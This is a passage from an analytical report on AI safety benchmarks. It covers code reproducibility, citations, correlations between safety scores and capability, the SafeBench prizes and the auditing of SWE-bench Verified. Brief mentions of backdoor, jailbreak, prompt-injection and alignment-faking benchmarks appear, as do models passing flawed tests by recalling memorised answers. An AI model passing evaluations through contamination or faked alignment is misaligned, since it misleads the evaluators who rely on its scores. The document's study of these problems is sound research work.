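The test can't distinguish code that never worked from code that stopped working when the libraries changed, and it covered only benchmarks. By automated measures, the benchmarks' code was somewhat better than the other safety papers' code. It averaged 5.9 out of 10 on Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style, compared with 5.2 for the other papers.

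Benchmark authors also maintained their code more actively than the other authors. They made about twice as many changes per day and answered users' reports 254 hours sooner on average. The evidence is strongest for the number of changes, but those counts include the original development work, so they overstate maintenance. The difference in reply times is barely significant (p = 0.044), and with eight measures tested at once, one or two such results could easily be luck. The time since the last change did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that benchmark authors maintained their code for longer.

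### Working code and citations

Benchmarks with runnable code gathered citations significantly faster than benchmarks without accessible code (p = 0.004). The smaller group whose code ran without modification also gathered them significantly faster (p = 0.005). Benchmarks whose code needed repairs did not gather citations significantly faster than those without accessible code.

This is only weak evidence that code that works the first time earns a paper more citations. At most seven benchmarks lacked accessible code, so a few unpopular papers could have produced the result. Direct comparisons between code that worked immediately and code that needed repairs were inconclusive. Working code plausibly attracts users who then cite the paper, but a capable, well-funded team might also produce both better code and a better benchmark.

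Neither coding standards nor maintenance frequency correlated significantly with citations. Chu and colleagues suggest that researchers are pragmatic and care whether code works, but not whether it is tidy. But the sample is too small to rule out moderate relationships. With 27 code repositories, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant, and more after their correction for testing many measures at once.

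### Different repairs, different scores

Of the 27 benchmarks with public repositories, 21 use OpenAI's Python library, which lets a program send questions to a model and receive its answers. Version 1.0.0 replaced the library's commands for doing this. Four benchmarks still used the old commands but did not specify a library version, so a new user would install the current one and the code would fail. Two others mixed old and new commands, so no single version could run them. A user who repairs a benchmark may also change what it measures.

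One tester repaired these benchmarks by rewriting the commands according to OpenAI's instructions. The other added code that translated between the old and new commands, or altered the library itself. Both got the benchmarks to run, but neither repair was part of the published benchmark, and a reader who sees only the final score wouldn't know which one the researchers had used.

For example, suppose a benchmark sends a model 500 requests and counts the unsafe answers, but 20 requests fail because of a poor connection. One repaired version of the benchmark records each failure as a blank answer, which the scoring program counts as safe. Another sends the 20 requests again, and ten of the new answers are unsafe. The second version gives the same model an unsafe-answer rate two percentage points higher than the first, which could be enough to change its place in a ranking.

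Chu and colleagues cite users' reports that different versions of the library can produce noticeably different answers to the same question, but they didn't measure how much the testers' repairs changed any scores. *SafetyRepro* (2026) provides more direct evidence that software matters. It ran one model with nominally the same settings through three widely used evaluation packages on three safety benchmarks. The packages scored different things, even though specialists maintain all three.

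A company can also alter a model without changing its name. For this reason, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, recorded the date and time of each test of a commercial model. The audit also rescored stored answers with different scoring rules, which separates the effect of scoring from any change in the model. Benchmark users could make their results easier to compare by publishing the model's answers and their repaired code along with the score.

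### Whether maintenance pays

Chu and colleagues blame the state of the code on academic incentives. They argue that citations and peer review don't depend on code quality, so authors have little reason to maintain their code. Users, often early-career researchers, spend hours debugging it and have little influence over these incentives. They add that short-term funding and fast-changing libraries would make maintenance difficult anyway.

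Their own results only partly support this. The lack of a correlation between citations and maintenance fits the explanation. But benchmark authors maintained their code more actively than other authors, so something must motivate them. Perhaps they get more questions, because other people have to run a benchmark for it to succeed. In the survey, 20 of the 42 respondents said that better code makes them more willing to cite a paper, and 14 said it makes no difference. People may overstate how much they care about quality, but these answers don't suggest that code quality is irrelevant to citations.

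Larger studies also find that papers with code get more citations. In *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) examined papers accepted at five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. Papers with public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Earlier research found smaller differences. *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research* (2020) describes two such studies. In one, papers that linked to their code or data had slightly more citations. The other had a similar but inconclusive result for papers whose code or data had passed a formal check.

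None of these comparisons proves that sharing code causes citations, since stronger teams may be more willing to share. Authors also don't seem strongly motivated by the prospect of citations, because the share of papers with public code fell at all five conferences in 2025. The studies cover only the release of code, which takes much less commitment than keeping it working for years.

The claim about peer review was more accurate for ordinary conference papers than it now is for benchmarks. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that NeurIPS and three other major conferences encourage authors to submit code but don't require reviewers to read it. The NeurIPS benchmark track is stricter. Its 2026 call for papers requires code at submission when the main contribution is something others will run, such as a benchmark suite. The code must be documented and executable, and the organisers can reject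 a paper without review if it isn't. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to consider whether another team could re-run a benchmark from the paper. But the same guidelines only "strongly" encourage code for papers on benchmark design and let authors justify leaving it out, so enforcement may vary.

Security conferences have gone further in some ways. USENIX, which runs a leading one, rejects accepted papers in 2026 unless their authors share their code and data or have a satisfactory reason not to. A committee checks that the material is available. Checks on whether it works and reproduces the paper's results are optional, according to USENIX's *Submission instructions*. The statistics page *USENIX Security* lists 394 papers with available material in 2025, of which 204 passed the check that it works and 150 passed the check on results.

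All these checks take place around the time of publication. A benchmark could pass every one and stop working a year later when a library changes, with no consequences for its authors. Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) similarly argue in *Position Paper: Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research* that such checks validate individual claims without creating shared foundations that last. Incentives therefore explain the lack of maintenance better than they explain code that was broken on release, which reviewers can now catch.

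A better test would follow the same benchmarks over time. When a library update breaks some benchmarks but not others, researchers could compare how citations to the two groups change afterwards, and check whether citations recover for the broken benchmarks that authors repair quickly. If citations barely respond, authors do have little to gain from repairs. Six affected benchmarks are too few for this test, but it would work on a larger collection.

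## Safety benchmarks and capability benchmarks of the same age

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* left out capability benchmarks, and no published study seems to have compared the citations of safety and capability benchmarks of the same age. That comparison would be the obvious way to find out whether capability benchmarks earn more credit.

### Five possible pairs

Each row below pairs a well-known safety benchmark with a well-known capability benchmark released within three months of it.

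| Safety benchmark | Capability benchmark | Main problem with the pair |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgements), August 2020 | MMLU, September 2020 | MMLU's makers ask users to cite ETHICS too |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), September 2021 | GSM8K (school mathematics), October 2021 | TruthfulQA scores closely follow general capability |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests), February 2024 | GPQA (graduate-level science), November 2023 | GPQA's makers also intended it for safety research |
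| OR-Bench (not refusing harmless requests), May 2024 | MMLU-Pro, June 2024 | MMLU-Pro replaced a test that was already famous |
| AgentDojo (ignoring planted instructions), June 2024 | τ-bench (customer-service tasks), June 2024 | AgentDojo also measures how well agents do their work |

A fair comparison would take both citation counts from the same database on the same day and divide each by the benchmark's age in months. In December 2026, GPQA is 37 months old and HarmBench is 34, so GPQA needs about 9% more citations to match HarmBench's monthly rate. Nobody seems to have published same-day counts for these pairs, and five pairs would be too few to prove much. Even if safety and capability benchmarks were cited at equal rates in general, one type would lead in all five pairs by chance one time in 16.

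The choice of pairs is a bigger problem. All ten benchmarks are famous, so they can't show what an ordinary safety benchmark earns. Choosing different pairs could also easily reverse the result.

ETHICS and MMLU are the best-matched pair. Their papers share five authors and appeared at the same conference, ICLR 2021. This removes much of the effect of author prominence, which correlated strongly with citations in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*. But MMLU's questions about moral scenarios come from ETHICS, and its code page includes a request to cite both papers, so some of ETHICS's citations result from MMLU's success.

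Rankings of conference papers are a poor substitute for citation counts. Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2024 Paper* (2026) ranks HarmBench seventh, and its *Most Influential ICLR 2021 Paper* (2026) ranks MMLU fourth. Each ranking covers a different conference and year, so fourth isn't necessarily better than seventh. The rankings only show that a safety benchmark can come close to the top of a leading conference.

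A better study would compare the citations of all the safety benchmarks in the 2024 NeurIPS benchmark track, which accepted about 460 papers, with those of the other benchmarks in the track. All the papers would have the same venue and almost the same age. Suppose 46 of them were safety benchmarks and the rest were capability benchmarks. If every safety benchmark were paired with every capability benchmark, the difference would be statistically significant if one kind had more citations in at least about 59% of the pairs. But researchers disagree about which benchmarks measure safety, so someone would first have to classify them.

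### What AdvBench's citations are for

Solanke reports at least 2,600 citations for AdvBench, which seems to show that a safety benchmark can earn a lot of credit. The preprint came out in July 2023 and Solanke's catalogue in 2026, so AdvBench received roughly 60 to 90 citations a month on average.

The paper that introduced AdvBench used it only as a set of requests for testing an attack method. Later papers may cite it for the requests, for the attack, or as an example of research on attacks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the attack but took its harmful requests from HarmBench, so it adds to the AdvBench paper's citation count without having used AdvBench.

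No published count separates these reasons. In the study of software datasets by Kotti and colleagues, about 38% of citations came with actual use of the data. At that rate AdvBench would have about 980 uses, but software datasets are so different that this figure is only an illustration. Someone could easily check directly by reading a random sample of 200 citing papers and recording which ones ran the test set, which would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Many papers probably used both the requests and the attack, and nobody can tell whether those papers would have cited AdvBench for the test set alone.

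The total does show that researchers will cite safety work heavily without waiting for peer review. Among the benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue with a known venue, the largest group, 46, are preprints. How much this helps the authors' careers depends on the hiring committee. A committee that counts conference papers would give them no credit for AdvBench, while one that counts citations would credit them for the attack as well as the benchmark.

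### Counts of safety research as a whole

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project, has the most favourable figures for safety. ETO identified about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. They averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles overall.

These averages cover every kind of research article, and ETO doesn't report a separate one for benchmarks. ETO identifies safety articles with a classifier trained to apply a very broad definition, which includes bias, robustness to unusual inputs and ways of explaining a system's decisions. Articles that rely on benchmark gains to show their value are less likely to count as safety. Much routine work that slightly improves scores therefore lowers the average for AI as a whole but not for safety.

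The authors' locations might also explain part of the difference. In ETO's newer data, for 2019 to 2024, safety articles with an American author averaged 48.1 citations, those with a Chinese author 35.5, and those with an Indian author 13. ETO reports that Chinese authors tend to be less common in safety than in AI research overall. If American authors are correspondingly more common, that alone would raise the average for safety articles.

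Age probably lowered the citation counts of safety articles. The number of these articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, so many were recent and had had little time to gather citations. Their lead of 28 to 16 is therefore decent evidence against a general penalty for safety research, but weak evidence about benchmarks.

AI safety's share of papers at the leading conferences has also grown, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, excluding that year's NeurIPS. These figures come from using a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted to the main programmes of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. The figures don't measure citations. They also don't show that reviewers favour safety papers, because the rise could come entirely from more submissions.

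Only 55 of the 2,328 papers were about evaluating dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. This category excludes most safety benchmarks, so the low count doesn't show that safety evaluations rarely get published. Tests of resistance to attack belong in other categories, such as red-teaming, which had 286 papers. The classification treats truthfulness and fairness as separate from safety, so it would probably exclude TruthfulQA. It also leaves out the NeurIPS benchmark track, which probably contains many of the relevant papers.

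Solanke's catalogue classes seven of its 195 benchmarks as popular, but that count is hard to interpret. "Popular" is a tier on a scale of complexity, whose other tiers (high, medium and low) describe how demanding a benchmark is, and nobody has applied the scale to capability benchmarks. A catalogue of capability benchmarks might well have an equally small popular tier, since half of the vision and language benchmarks that Ott and colleagues examined had results from fewer than three points in time.

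Catalogues of safety benchmarks also differ on whether the number of new ones rose or fell in 2024. Solanke reports an 18% fall. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that the number of new ones rose from 43 in 2023 to 59 in 2024. They included only text datasets and counted some made for training, but this wouldn't obviously turn a fall into a rise. The measured share of safety benchmarks that become popular depends on how many obscure ones the compiler finds.

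### When a safety test measures capability

All these comparisons assume that safety benchmarks measure something other than capability. Ren and colleagues, many of them from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, tested this assumption by checking whether more capable models score higher on safety benchmarks.

The researchers first calculated a single general capability score for each model. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most between models. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model, and *w* is the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is (*Bw*)ᵢ. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' benchmark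 scores.

Next, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark. It compares ranks. For *n* models without ties, where *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks, the correlation is:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*dᵢ*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety test. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and *ρ* is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. The safety test puts the models in nearly the same order as the capability ranking.

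To judge what counts as high, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of two American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They call anything below 40% low. These are some of their results, with every score arranged so that higher means safer:

| Test | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
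|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Supervising AI on questions that are hard for humans | 77.7% |
| HarmBench requests, with three kinds of attack | Refusing harmful requests | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
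| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. They call the resulting risk safetywashing, in which people present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

WMDP has a negative correlation because its scoring rewards fewer correct answers. If it rewarded correct answers instead, the same questions would have a correlation of plus 81% to 88% and look like an ordinary knowledge test. Ren and colleagues argue that with the scoring reversed, a company can't improve its WMDP score simply by training a more capable model.

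TruthfulQA is the clearest example of a benchmark that can earn safety citations for measuring capability. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, lists it among the automatic safety benchmarks. *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on false answers, describes it as one of the most cited tests of factual accuracy and says that model reports often use it. A company can therefore train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and report the result under safety. TruthfulQA then gains a citation, which anyone comparing the two kinds of benchmark would add to the safety total. If TruthfulQA and ETHICS counted as capability benchmarks instead, two of the five pairs would have no safety benchmark.

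Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why people attach the safety label too readily. Work by well-known safety researchers counts as safety by association, companies want good publicity, and applicants want grants for safety research. All three are plausible, but the study measured only models' scores, so it doesn't show how often any of them is the cause.

Some of its authors also had a stake in the results. Dan Hendrycks, who proposed the study, helped build ETHICS, HarmBench, WMDP and MMLU. The study found low correlations for attacks using HarmBench's requests and judged that WMDP was not prone to safetywashing. But ETHICS had one of the highest correlations, so the method didn't simply favour the group's own benchmarks.

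### Objections and later tests

A benchmark can still be useful for safety research when its scores correlate highly with capability across models. Researchers can apply a safety technique to one model and compare its scores before and after, which holds most of the model's capability constant. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this for the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth. Its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5%, because it rewards correct answers as well as accurate statements of uncertainty. It may still work well for comparing two techniques on the same model.

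They reply that people stop following such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. They point to BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous, and a model should decline to guess the answers. Others serve as a control and contain enough information for a definite answer. Scores on the control questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety.

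A benchmark's correlation with capability can also change as models improve. According to *HalluLens*, the original TruthfulQA paper showed in 2021 that larger models tended to be less truthful. By 2024 the relationship had reversed in chat models, and even in models without chat training the correlation was 69.7%. A study that sorted benchmarks by their correlations would therefore have to say when it measured them.

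Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a larger test with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models similarly. Capability benchmarks agreed well, even across capability groups. Safety benchmarks often disagreed within their own group. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlations with capability were negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

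Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ was in the right group by taking its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracting its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ's accuracy score behaves more like a reasoning test than a bias test. That score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. BBQ also produces a bias score, and a citation to the BBQ paper doesn't show which score the citing paper used.

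OR-Bench, which tests for unnecessary refusals, gave the opposite result. It fitted its own group much better than any of the three capability groups tested, by 0.52 to 0.62. That makes it one of the safer choices for comparison with capability benchmarks, although some people would call unnecessary refusals a usability problem rather than a safety problem.

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from their format. Two benchmarks' both using a language model to grade free-text answers was a better predictor of similar rankings than their measuring the same concept. Desai and colleagues also warn that safety benchmarks may disagree because safety has many parts, so weak correlations don't prove that a benchmark is badly built.

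A safety benchmark can look like a capability test under one scoring method but not another. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model decides whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, the main score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of harmless records correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 on the first nine models, which suggests that a few models are not enough to classify a benchmark.

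The main R-Judge score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and its F1 is 2*π*/(1 + *π*), where *π* is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge, *π* is 0.527, so this program would score 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 real models scored.

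Wang, Han and colleagues found more agreement between two tests with a similar purpose. After they adjusted for MMLU and GPQA scores, AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of harmful requests. But the smallest Llama 3.1 model in the study had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models and the worst record for recognising harmless actions in R-Judge. A developer who wants a good safety result can choose between these tests, and that choice probably spreads citations across more benchmarks.

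Correlations also can't show what should count as safety. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and argue that these tests judge a system's potential for harm, which depends on who uses it and how. A newer model may be more dangerous because it is better at chemistry. On this view, a test of dangerous knowledge can be a legitimate safety benchmark even though it measures capability. Anyone comparing citations would have to decide whether to classify benchmarks by their purpose or by what determines their scores, and the two methods would classify some of the most cited benchmarks differently.

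### Prizes for safety benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety also tried to reward safety benchmarks directly, with a competition called SafeBench. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences funded the prizes, which totalled $250,000. The competition, announced in *$250K in Prizes*, opened on 25 March 2024 and closed 11 months later.

Teams could enter a paper if they had published it after the opening date, or else submit a detailed description with source code. *$250K in Prizes* also required public code and data by default, with case-by-case exceptions for data on dangerous capabilities. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good progress on it would do, and how easy the results were to evaluate. They chose eight winners from nearly 100 entries:

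| Prize | Benchmark | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Cybench | 40 professional-level tasks from hacking contests |
| $50,000 | AgentDojo | Attacks on agents that handle untrusted data |
| $50,000 | BackdoorLLM | Hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour |
| $20,000 | CVE-Bench | Exploiting 40 critical flaws in web applications |
| $20,000 | JailBreakV | Attacks on models that accept images as well as text |
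| $20,000 | Poser | Detecting models that only pretend to be aligned |
| $20,000 | SAD | Models' knowledge of themselves and their situation |
| $20,000 | BioLP-bench | Finding errors in biology laboratory protocols |

Four of the eight safety prize winners (Cybench, CVE-Bench, SAD and BioLP-bench) measure what a model can do, and a more capable model will usually score higher. They count as safety benchmarks because the abilities they test could be dangerous. A company that sells AI for finding security flaws could cite Cybench to show that its product works, so safety benchmarks may earn some of their citations for measuring capability.

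The prizes mostly added to ordinary academic rewards. AgentDojo, from the company Invariant Labs and the university ETH Zurich, had already appeared at NeurIPS 2024 when it won. SAD appeared at the same conference, Cybench at ICLR 2025 and CVE-Bench at ICML 2025. By the time of the award, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic had used Cybench to test leading models. This testing gave Cybench important practical influence but may add few citations, because much of it never leads to an academic paper.

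It is hard to know whether the competition led anyone to build a benchmark. The prize money came to about $2,500 per entry, far less than the cost of months of work on a benchmark, and people could enter papers they would have written anyway. The publicity may have been worth more than the money to junior researchers. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes the award to Cybench as national recognition for a team made up largely of students. The prizes rewarded finished benchmarks, so they did little to support later maintenance.

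### Whether there is a credit gap

The best argument that safety benchmarks earn less credit is that fewer researchers have to report a score on any one of them. Röttger and colleagues found that reports on new models use only a small fraction of the available safety datasets and that each developer chooses its own. Different safety benchmarks also rank the same models differently, which makes it harder for the field to settle on one. One widely used exception is TruthfulQA, but its scores follow capability so closely that its success may be weak evidence of how the field rewards measuring safety.

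This explains how a gap could arise but doesn't show that one exists. Model developers also ignore most capability benchmarks, and Röttger and colleagues did not compare these with safety benchmarks.

Citation counts provide some evidence against a gap. ETO found that safety articles averaged more citations than AI articles in general, and *Benchmark of Benchmarks* found no significant difference between the citation rates of safety benchmarks and other safety papers. Together these findings suggest that a typical safety benchmark is cited no less than a typical AI paper. Safety benchmarks also gain citations when new datasets reuse their data, which doesn't depend on companies and is becoming more common. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 34 of the 59 new datasets from 2024 took some or all of their data from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before.

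But the two findings cover different years and define safety differently. More importantly, the average AI paper is the wrong comparison for somebody choosing between a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark, because an average capability benchmark might do better than both.

A large penalty for ordinary safety benchmarks seems unlikely. A gap is more plausible among the most successful benchmarks, since hardly any safety test has become as standard in model reports as MMLU did. The size of that gap depends heavily on which benchmarks are classified as safety benchmarks. If TruthfulQA is included, safety has at least one benchmark that model reports have used for years. Otherwise, the best-known candidates are HarmBench, which is much newer, and AdvBench, whose citations are partly for an attack introduced in the same paper.

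## SWE-bench: the careers of its builders and the work of its checkers

SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can fix real problems in software. Citations matter to researchers largely because they can lead to jobs, and several of SWE-bench's builders describe their careers on their own websites. OpenAI published a detailed account of how software developers checked the benchmark's tasks.

### From bug report to score

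Six researchers from Princeton and one from the University of Chicago built SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023). They took its tasks from GitHub, where users of open-source software report bugs as "issues" and programmers propose fixes as sets of code changes called "pull requests". The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that a project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and dropped any pull request that didn't turn at least one failing test into a passing one. This left 2,294 tasks.

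The process needed very little human work, so the team could produce thousands of realistic tasks. But it couldn't detect issues too vague to act on or tests that reject correct solutions.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from the algebra library SymPy. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed when given the expression (2\*x)/(x-1), because it tried to use a variable that had no value yet. The AI system receives this report and all the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. It has to find the function, work out why the variable has no value, and write a patch.

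The scoring program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One checks that `kernS` now returns the right expression, which it failed to do before the fix. The other checks that the patch hasn't broken features that already worked. The system gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

The original SWE-bench paper was an oral presentation at ICLR 2024, according to SWE-bench's *Citations* page. The best model in the paper resolved only 1.96% of the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues thought such a hard test might intimidate people, so they also released SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that were more self-contained. By August 2024 the best systems resolved 20% of the full test and 43% of Lite. OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge whether its models could work autonomously enough to pose a risk, and for that purpose a score that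 was too low could be as harmful as one that was too high.

### Screening 1,699 tasks

OpenAI suspected that some tasks were impossible, so it worked with the benchmark's authors to have 93 software developers with Python experience check a sample. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then separately reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, or about 55 reviews per developer. They rated each task from 0 to 3 on two possible faults, an unclear issue and tests that reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one developer was enough to remove the task.

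A task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn shows how a test can be unfair. The issue described a function that ignored its `copy` setting. The project's developers had decided to remove the setting, though a reasonable programmer might make it work instead. The test requires a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on, including the version in which the setting would disappear. The AI system can't see their discussion, so it has practically no chance of passing.

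The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, so at least 31% must have had both faults. About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI chose 500 of them for the new version, SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the hardest as possible.

The 68.3% figure overstates how much of SWE-bench was unusable, because a single strict reviewer could remove a task. If each of the three developers reviewing a task wrongly flagged 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, they would remove 27% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepts that the filter was probably too strict, but it preferred losing good tasks to keeping bad ones.

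OpenAI's highest score with its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on Verified. These figures give a rough success rate for the removed tasks. If the model passed 33.2% of the surviving tasks, which were 31.7% of the original test, they account for 10.5 of the original 16 points. The other 5.5 points must come from the removed 68.3%, a success rate of about 8%. So the removed tasks were much harder to pass, but many were not impossible.

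Some of the increase could have come from Verified having easier tasks. To check this, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long the developers thought a fix would take. Scores also rose within the groups, most clearly for the easier tasks, which suggests that removing unfair tasks contributed to the increase.

### Faults that the screening missed

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models, but 18 months later OpenAI stopped reporting them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

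The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a solution that used any other name crashed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the issue. One SymPy task came from a pull request that fixed three problems, but the task description covered only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

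The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its model had trouble with. Even if every other task in Verified were sound, the 82 faulty tasks would make up 16.4% of the 500. Each of the 82 had passed review by three developers in 2024. Those developers may have missed the faults without being careless, because the later audit had twice as many reviewers per task, and they could use a strong model's failures to decide where to look.

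Faulty tasks should have made scores above about 84% nearly impossible, and the best score had reached 80.9%. OpenAI found that models could pass some of the faulty tasks because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over the previous six months.

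OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's model reproduced one task's description and fix when given only its identification number. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge of a test that ranks its models against its competitors', but it reported the problem in its own model too. It recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder cases.

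Some groups kept using Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes evaluations that use 484 of the tasks, which Epoch AI validated on its own systems. The original team's SWE-bench website still offered the Verified leaderboard in May 2026. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has archived its SWE-bench results. In November 2025, John Yang, one of the two lead builders of SWE-bench, wrote a post for its blog about detecting cheating in submissions to Verified by comparing AI systems' solutions with the real ones.

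### Credit for building and checking

The builders published a conference paper, while both rounds of checking appeared as posts on OpenAI's website.

| | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | The later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | August 2024 | February 2026 |
| Form | Conference paper | Company post | Company post |
| Authors | Seven people | 16 people, including both lead builders | "OpenAI" |
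| Who reviewed the tasks | – | 93 unnamed developers | At least six unnamed engineers per task |

The difference affects how other researchers give credit. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), a paper on training small models to fix software, ran all its issue-solving experiments on Verified. It cites the original as "Jimenez et al., 2024" and Verified as "OpenAI, 2024". The second citation omits the names of Verified's 16 authors, six of whom contributed equally as lead authors. A Princeton page on *SWE-bench Verified* likewise lists a paper by Jimenez and colleagues for the original and an OpenAI blog post for Verified.

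Two examples can't show how common this is, but a citation to "OpenAI" is unlikely to raise anybody's h-index. OpenAI's employees may not mind, because the company can reward them directly. The lost citations would matter more to an employee who later applied for a university job.

The original authors gained citations from the check, since papers that report scores on Verified also cite SWE-bench. Yang lists Verified among his creations, which is reasonable because he is a named author of the post. But the independent audit of MMLU competed with the original for citations.

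People who found the faults early received different kinds of credit. OpenAI thanks Tao Lin in its acknowledgements for first pointing out many of them. It also notes that Xia and colleagues identified such problems at the same time. They reported their findings in a paper that other researchers could also cite for its coding system, Agentless.

Very little is publicly known about the 93 developers. OpenAI describes them as professionals, not necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed. Its post thanks them as a group but doesn't give their names, employers or pay. OpenAI did release all their ratings, so anyone can inspect the work. By contrast, the 14 experts who checked MMLU were co-authors of the resulting paper. But the hired developers may have wanted only to be paid, whereas academic experts need papers.

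### Where the builders went

The builders' own pages show fairly well what four of the seven did next, and Caixin Global (2026) reports on Shunyu Yao's latest job.

| Builder | Position at Princeton | Later work | Other notable projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Jimenez | Doctoral student | AI researcher | SWE-agent, a system for fixing software |
| John Yang | Master's student and research assistant | Doctoral student at Stanford | InterCode, a coding benchmark, and SWE-agent |
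| Shunyu Yao | Doctoral student | Researcher at OpenAI, then head of foundation-model research at Tencent | ReAct, a method for building AI agents |
| Ofir Press | Postdoctoral researcher | Develops new benchmarks | ALiBi, a method for handling long texts |

Yao has the most striking career. He joined OpenAI in June 2024, straight after his doctorate and eight months after SWE-bench came out, and by January 2026 he was leading the development of Tencent's main AI models. His rise may not be simply a reward for SWE-bench, because an employer could have hired him for ReAct alone. Yao's *Research Statement* lists benchmarks as only one of three main contributions, alongside methods for AI agents and a theoretical framework. Innovators Under 35's *Shunyu Yao* page, which marks an award he won in 2024, emphasises ReAct.

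Yang's career has more to do with benchmarks. Most of the projects on his page are benchmarks or related tools, and a Latent Space interview with him describes his path from Princeton through SWE-bench to his doctorate at Stanford. But he had already worked on InterCode, which appeared in the NeurIPS benchmark track in 2023, so he might have got into Stanford without SWE-bench.

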